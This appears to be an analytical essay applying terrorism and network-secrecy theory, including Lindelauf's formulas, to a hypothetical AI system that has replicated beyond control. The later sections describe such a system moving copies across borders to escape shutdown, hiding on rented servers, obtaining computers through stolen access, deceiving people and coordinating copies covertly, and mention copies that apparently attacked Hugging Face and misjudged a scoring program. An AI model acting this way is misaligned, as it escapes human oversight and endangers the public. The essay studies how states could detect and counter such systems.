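Other scholars studied the network itself. Around 2001 many writers thought that networks had an advantage over hierarchies, because a network could keep working after an enemy destroyed part of it. Miles Kahler's *Networked Politics* (2009) distinguished two meanings of "network". A network can be a structure, a pattern of ties (such as the payment links between SWIFT's banks) that affects its members whether or not they have a common purpose. It can also be an actor, a form of organization that people use to pursue a shared goal. It makes sense to ask whether a network is effective only if it is an actor.

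Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Calvert Jones argued in 2008 that illegal networks are weaker than they look. Members who know little about each other can't easily share information or settle disputes. Local groups take foolish risks with no superior to stop them. A network that grows beyond people who already trust one another also becomes easier to infiltrate. The two concluded that al-Qaeda might be less threatening than many people thought.

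Its leaders did struggle to control members. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later succeeded bin Laden, wrote to a member in Yemen, complaining about vague accounts and asking why he had bought a new fax machine when there were already two. The attacks of September 2001 also depended a good deal on hierarchy, since the leaders chose the pilots and paid the $400,000 to $500,000 the attacks cost. After the organization lost its Afghan bases, its supporters killed 52 people in London in 2005, but nobody managed another attack on the scale of 2001. This fits the argument, although better security could also explain it. Small groups could still learn from mistakes. In January 2000 al-Qaeda members in Aden overloaded a boat with explosives, and it sank before it reached an American warship. They salvaged the explosives, strengthened the boat and killed 17 sailors on the USS *Cole* that October.

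A basic difficulty is that the contacts a network needs in order to act can also give it away. Roy Lindelauf, Peter Borm and Herbert Hamers put this into mathematics in 2009. Suppose a network has *n* members and *m* links, that the police are equally likely to catch any member, and that catching one exposes everyone directly linked to that member. Secrecy, *S*, is the average share of the network that stays hidden:

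*S* = (*n*² − *n* − 2*m*)/*n*².

To measure communication, count the steps on the shortest route from each member to every other, and call the total *T*. The score is

*I* = *n*(*n* − 1)/*T*,

which equals 1 if everyone can reach everyone else directly.

In a star of five people, four members each know only the fifth, at the centre. If the police catch the central member, they find all five people. If they catch one of the others, they find two people, and three-fifths of the network stays hidden. The average share hidden is (0 + 4 × 0.6)/5 = 0.48. There are 20 routes, counting both directions. Eight take one step and twelve take two, so *T* is 32 and *I* is 20/32, or 0.625. The table applies the same formulas to other arrangements of five people.

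| Arrangement | Links | Secrecy | Communication | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 4 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Star | 4 | 0.48 | 0.625 | 0.30 |
| Ring | 5 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Everyone linked | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Lindelauf and colleagues treated the two aims as sides in a bargain and looked for the network with the highest product of the two scores, which here is the star. The result can change if a captured member gives away each contact only with probability *p*. The product is then 0.5 − 0.2*p* for the star and 0.8 − 0.8*p* for the network in which everyone is linked. The two are equal at *p* = 0.5, and when *p* is lower, members do better if everyone is linked.

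The star's advantage also depends on the police being no more likely to catch its centre than any other member. If they catch the centre with probability *a*, the star's secrecy is 0.6(1 − *a*), and the ring has the higher product once *a* exceeds about 0.29. A member who talks to everybody probably attracts enough attention to push *a* above that level. When Lindelauf and colleagues assumed that a member's risk of exposure rises with their importance, the best networks looked more like linked cells.

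Secrecy has made communication in real organizations slow and indirect. The Polish underground army had hundreds of thousands of members in the Second World War, and in a city an order took two or three days to pass from its commander-in-chief to an ordinary soldier. Valdis Krebs, who mapped the September 11 hijackers' contacts from press reports, found that two of them were on average almost five steps apart. A few meetings cut this to under three while they coordinated. The formulas assume a fixed network, so they don't account for a group that stays secret most of the time and connects its members briefly when needed.

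They also assume that someone chose the arrangement. Marc Sageman's 2004 study of al-Qaeda and related groups suggested that networks mostly grew along existing ties. Friendship had played an important part in a member's joining in about two-thirds of the cases for which he had information.

### Finding a host for an AI system

If an AI system's owner refuses to stop it, the theory treats the system as a weapon. A government that runs it is a sponsor, and a criminal group that runs it has a host state. The theory is harder to apply to a system that has replicated itself beyond anyone's control, which is still hypothetical. Such a system would not necessarily be violent, and none of the 2026 break-ins was. Keohane's definition of informal violence would fit a system that shut down hospitals without warning, for example, if the system counts as an actor. Booth and Dunne's definition of terrorism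 would also require it to be using the harm to influence, punish or take revenge on people.

Such a system would almost always have a host state, because almost every computer is on some state's territory, whereas a pirate can operate where no state rules. But the host might be willing and able to act and still not know the system is there. The United States could locate al-Qaeda's camps in Afghanistan and had already hit them with missiles in 1998. A copy of a model on a rented server is harder to find because it looks from outside much like any other customer's program.

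The Taliban had almost four weeks between the attacks and the first bombs to decide about bin Laden, and in that time they could hide him but not copy him. An AI system might move its copies to another country while diplomats were still asking the first country for help. Copying also weakens Carter's mechanism. Syria's decision about Öcalan mattered because there was only one of him. A host that switches off the copies on its own soil leaves any copies elsewhere running, so the injured state gains much less from threatening it.

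Large models, however, are harder to hide. The most capable ones need several specialized chips to run at a useful speed, and most of those chips are in data centres whose owners know how much electricity each customer uses. A small model could run unnoticed on ordinary computers. Tracing a system to its host therefore works if the system depends on scarce equipment that cannot be moved across the border with it.

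Some host states would be poorly placed to help. In what it calls its most speculative part, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) suggests that states worn down by war may give AI systems work in intelligence and administration because they are short of officials. These states may then struggle to notice a loss of control, work out which system caused it and intervene. The argument depends on such states having highly capable systems. If it is right, the systems that most need a capable host would be the most likely to end up in weak states.

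### Threats and demands

Governments could threaten some terrorists without relying on their fear of death. Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva argued in 2005 that a state could deter even highly motivated groups by threatening their political goals, or deter the people who gave them money and shelter. An AI system with no owner might have no such helpers, but a government could still obstruct its goal, for example by having a bank freeze its money.

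The second of Keohane's inequalities, the willingness to die, carries over to AI systems without the beliefs behind it. A hijacker had to be convinced that his death was worthwhile, whereas a replaceable copy of a model might need no convincing. Threatening to delete it would then deter it about as little as threatening to kill a hijacker who already planned to die. In both cases, making the attack unlikely to work is a better deterrent, since it requires only that the attacker prefer success to failure and estimate the chances of success fairly well. Accurate estimates cannot be taken for granted, because in the Hugging Face case the copies misjudged what the scoring program would check.

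Governments can also bargain with groups that make political demands. Bell's movements wanted recognition, territory or office, all of which states can grant, and several of their leaders later negotiated with the governments they had fought. But demands backed by terror often fail. In a 2006 study of 28 terrorist groups, Max Abrahms found that they had achieved 7 percent of their 42 policy objectives. He thought that attacks on civilians led governments to assume a group wanted to destroy their society, whatever its stated demands. Booth and Dunne note that the September 2001 attackers left no political testament, though bin Laden had earlier demanded that American forces leave Saudi Arabia.

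An ownerless AI system might demand nothing. If it was trying to raise a score or finish a task set by someone long gone, it would have no use for recognition or territory. Mendelsohn's explanation would fail here too, because the system would ignore the society of states, as a smuggler does, rather than reject it. States might still unite against the system for the harm it did, and the comparison with piracy, which depends on conduct rather than aims, covers that case. These theories could more easily explain a system that did make demands, and states might find it easier to deal with, provided it stopped when it got what it asked for.

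### Recruitment and trust

An armed network grows by persuading people, so a government can weaken it by making its cause less attractive or by arresting recruiters. An AI system would instead grow by obtaining computers, which would require money, stolen access or someone's identity papers, but no sympathizers. To act physically, it would probably have to hire or deceive people, which would give it some of a network's weaknesses, including accomplices who could inform the police.

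Practical skill has also travelled with people. Kempkey and colleagues argue that armed groups learn things in war zones they cannot learn from published sources, such as how to use drones under fire. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Cartel members have reportedly trained in Ukraine since then, though the rise began before those reports. Copying an AI model copies everything in its weights, so its skills spread without a teacher. The new copy would still have no experience of a particular place unless another copy had written that experience down.

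Sageman's recruits trusted each other because they were already friends. Copies of one model have no shared past, but they have the same weights, which may make them act alike without any contact. Lindelauf's formulas for communication and secrecy fit these copies badly, because both assume that members coordinate and expose each other only through links, which is true of people who have to be told the plan. Five copies that never exchange a message would score 0 for communication, because no route connects them, and 0.8 for secrecy, because catching one would expose no other. Yet they might still pursue the same task in much the same way, and an investigator who seized one could run it to learn how the other four were likely to behave.

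The formulas are more useful when copies do communicate. The copies that attacked Hugging Face used a shared message service, so their network resembled a star with a computer at its centre. This was efficient, but it also let investigators read the messages in one place. To stay hidden, a system would have to give up much of that efficiency, as the Polish underground did.

A network of AI copies might be easier to infiltrate than al-Qaeda, where an informer had to win the trust of people who had known each other for years. A government that had the model's weights could start a copy, give it different instructions and place it among the others. Those copies would have no reliable way to tell it apart unless they had some secret that the model itself did not contain.
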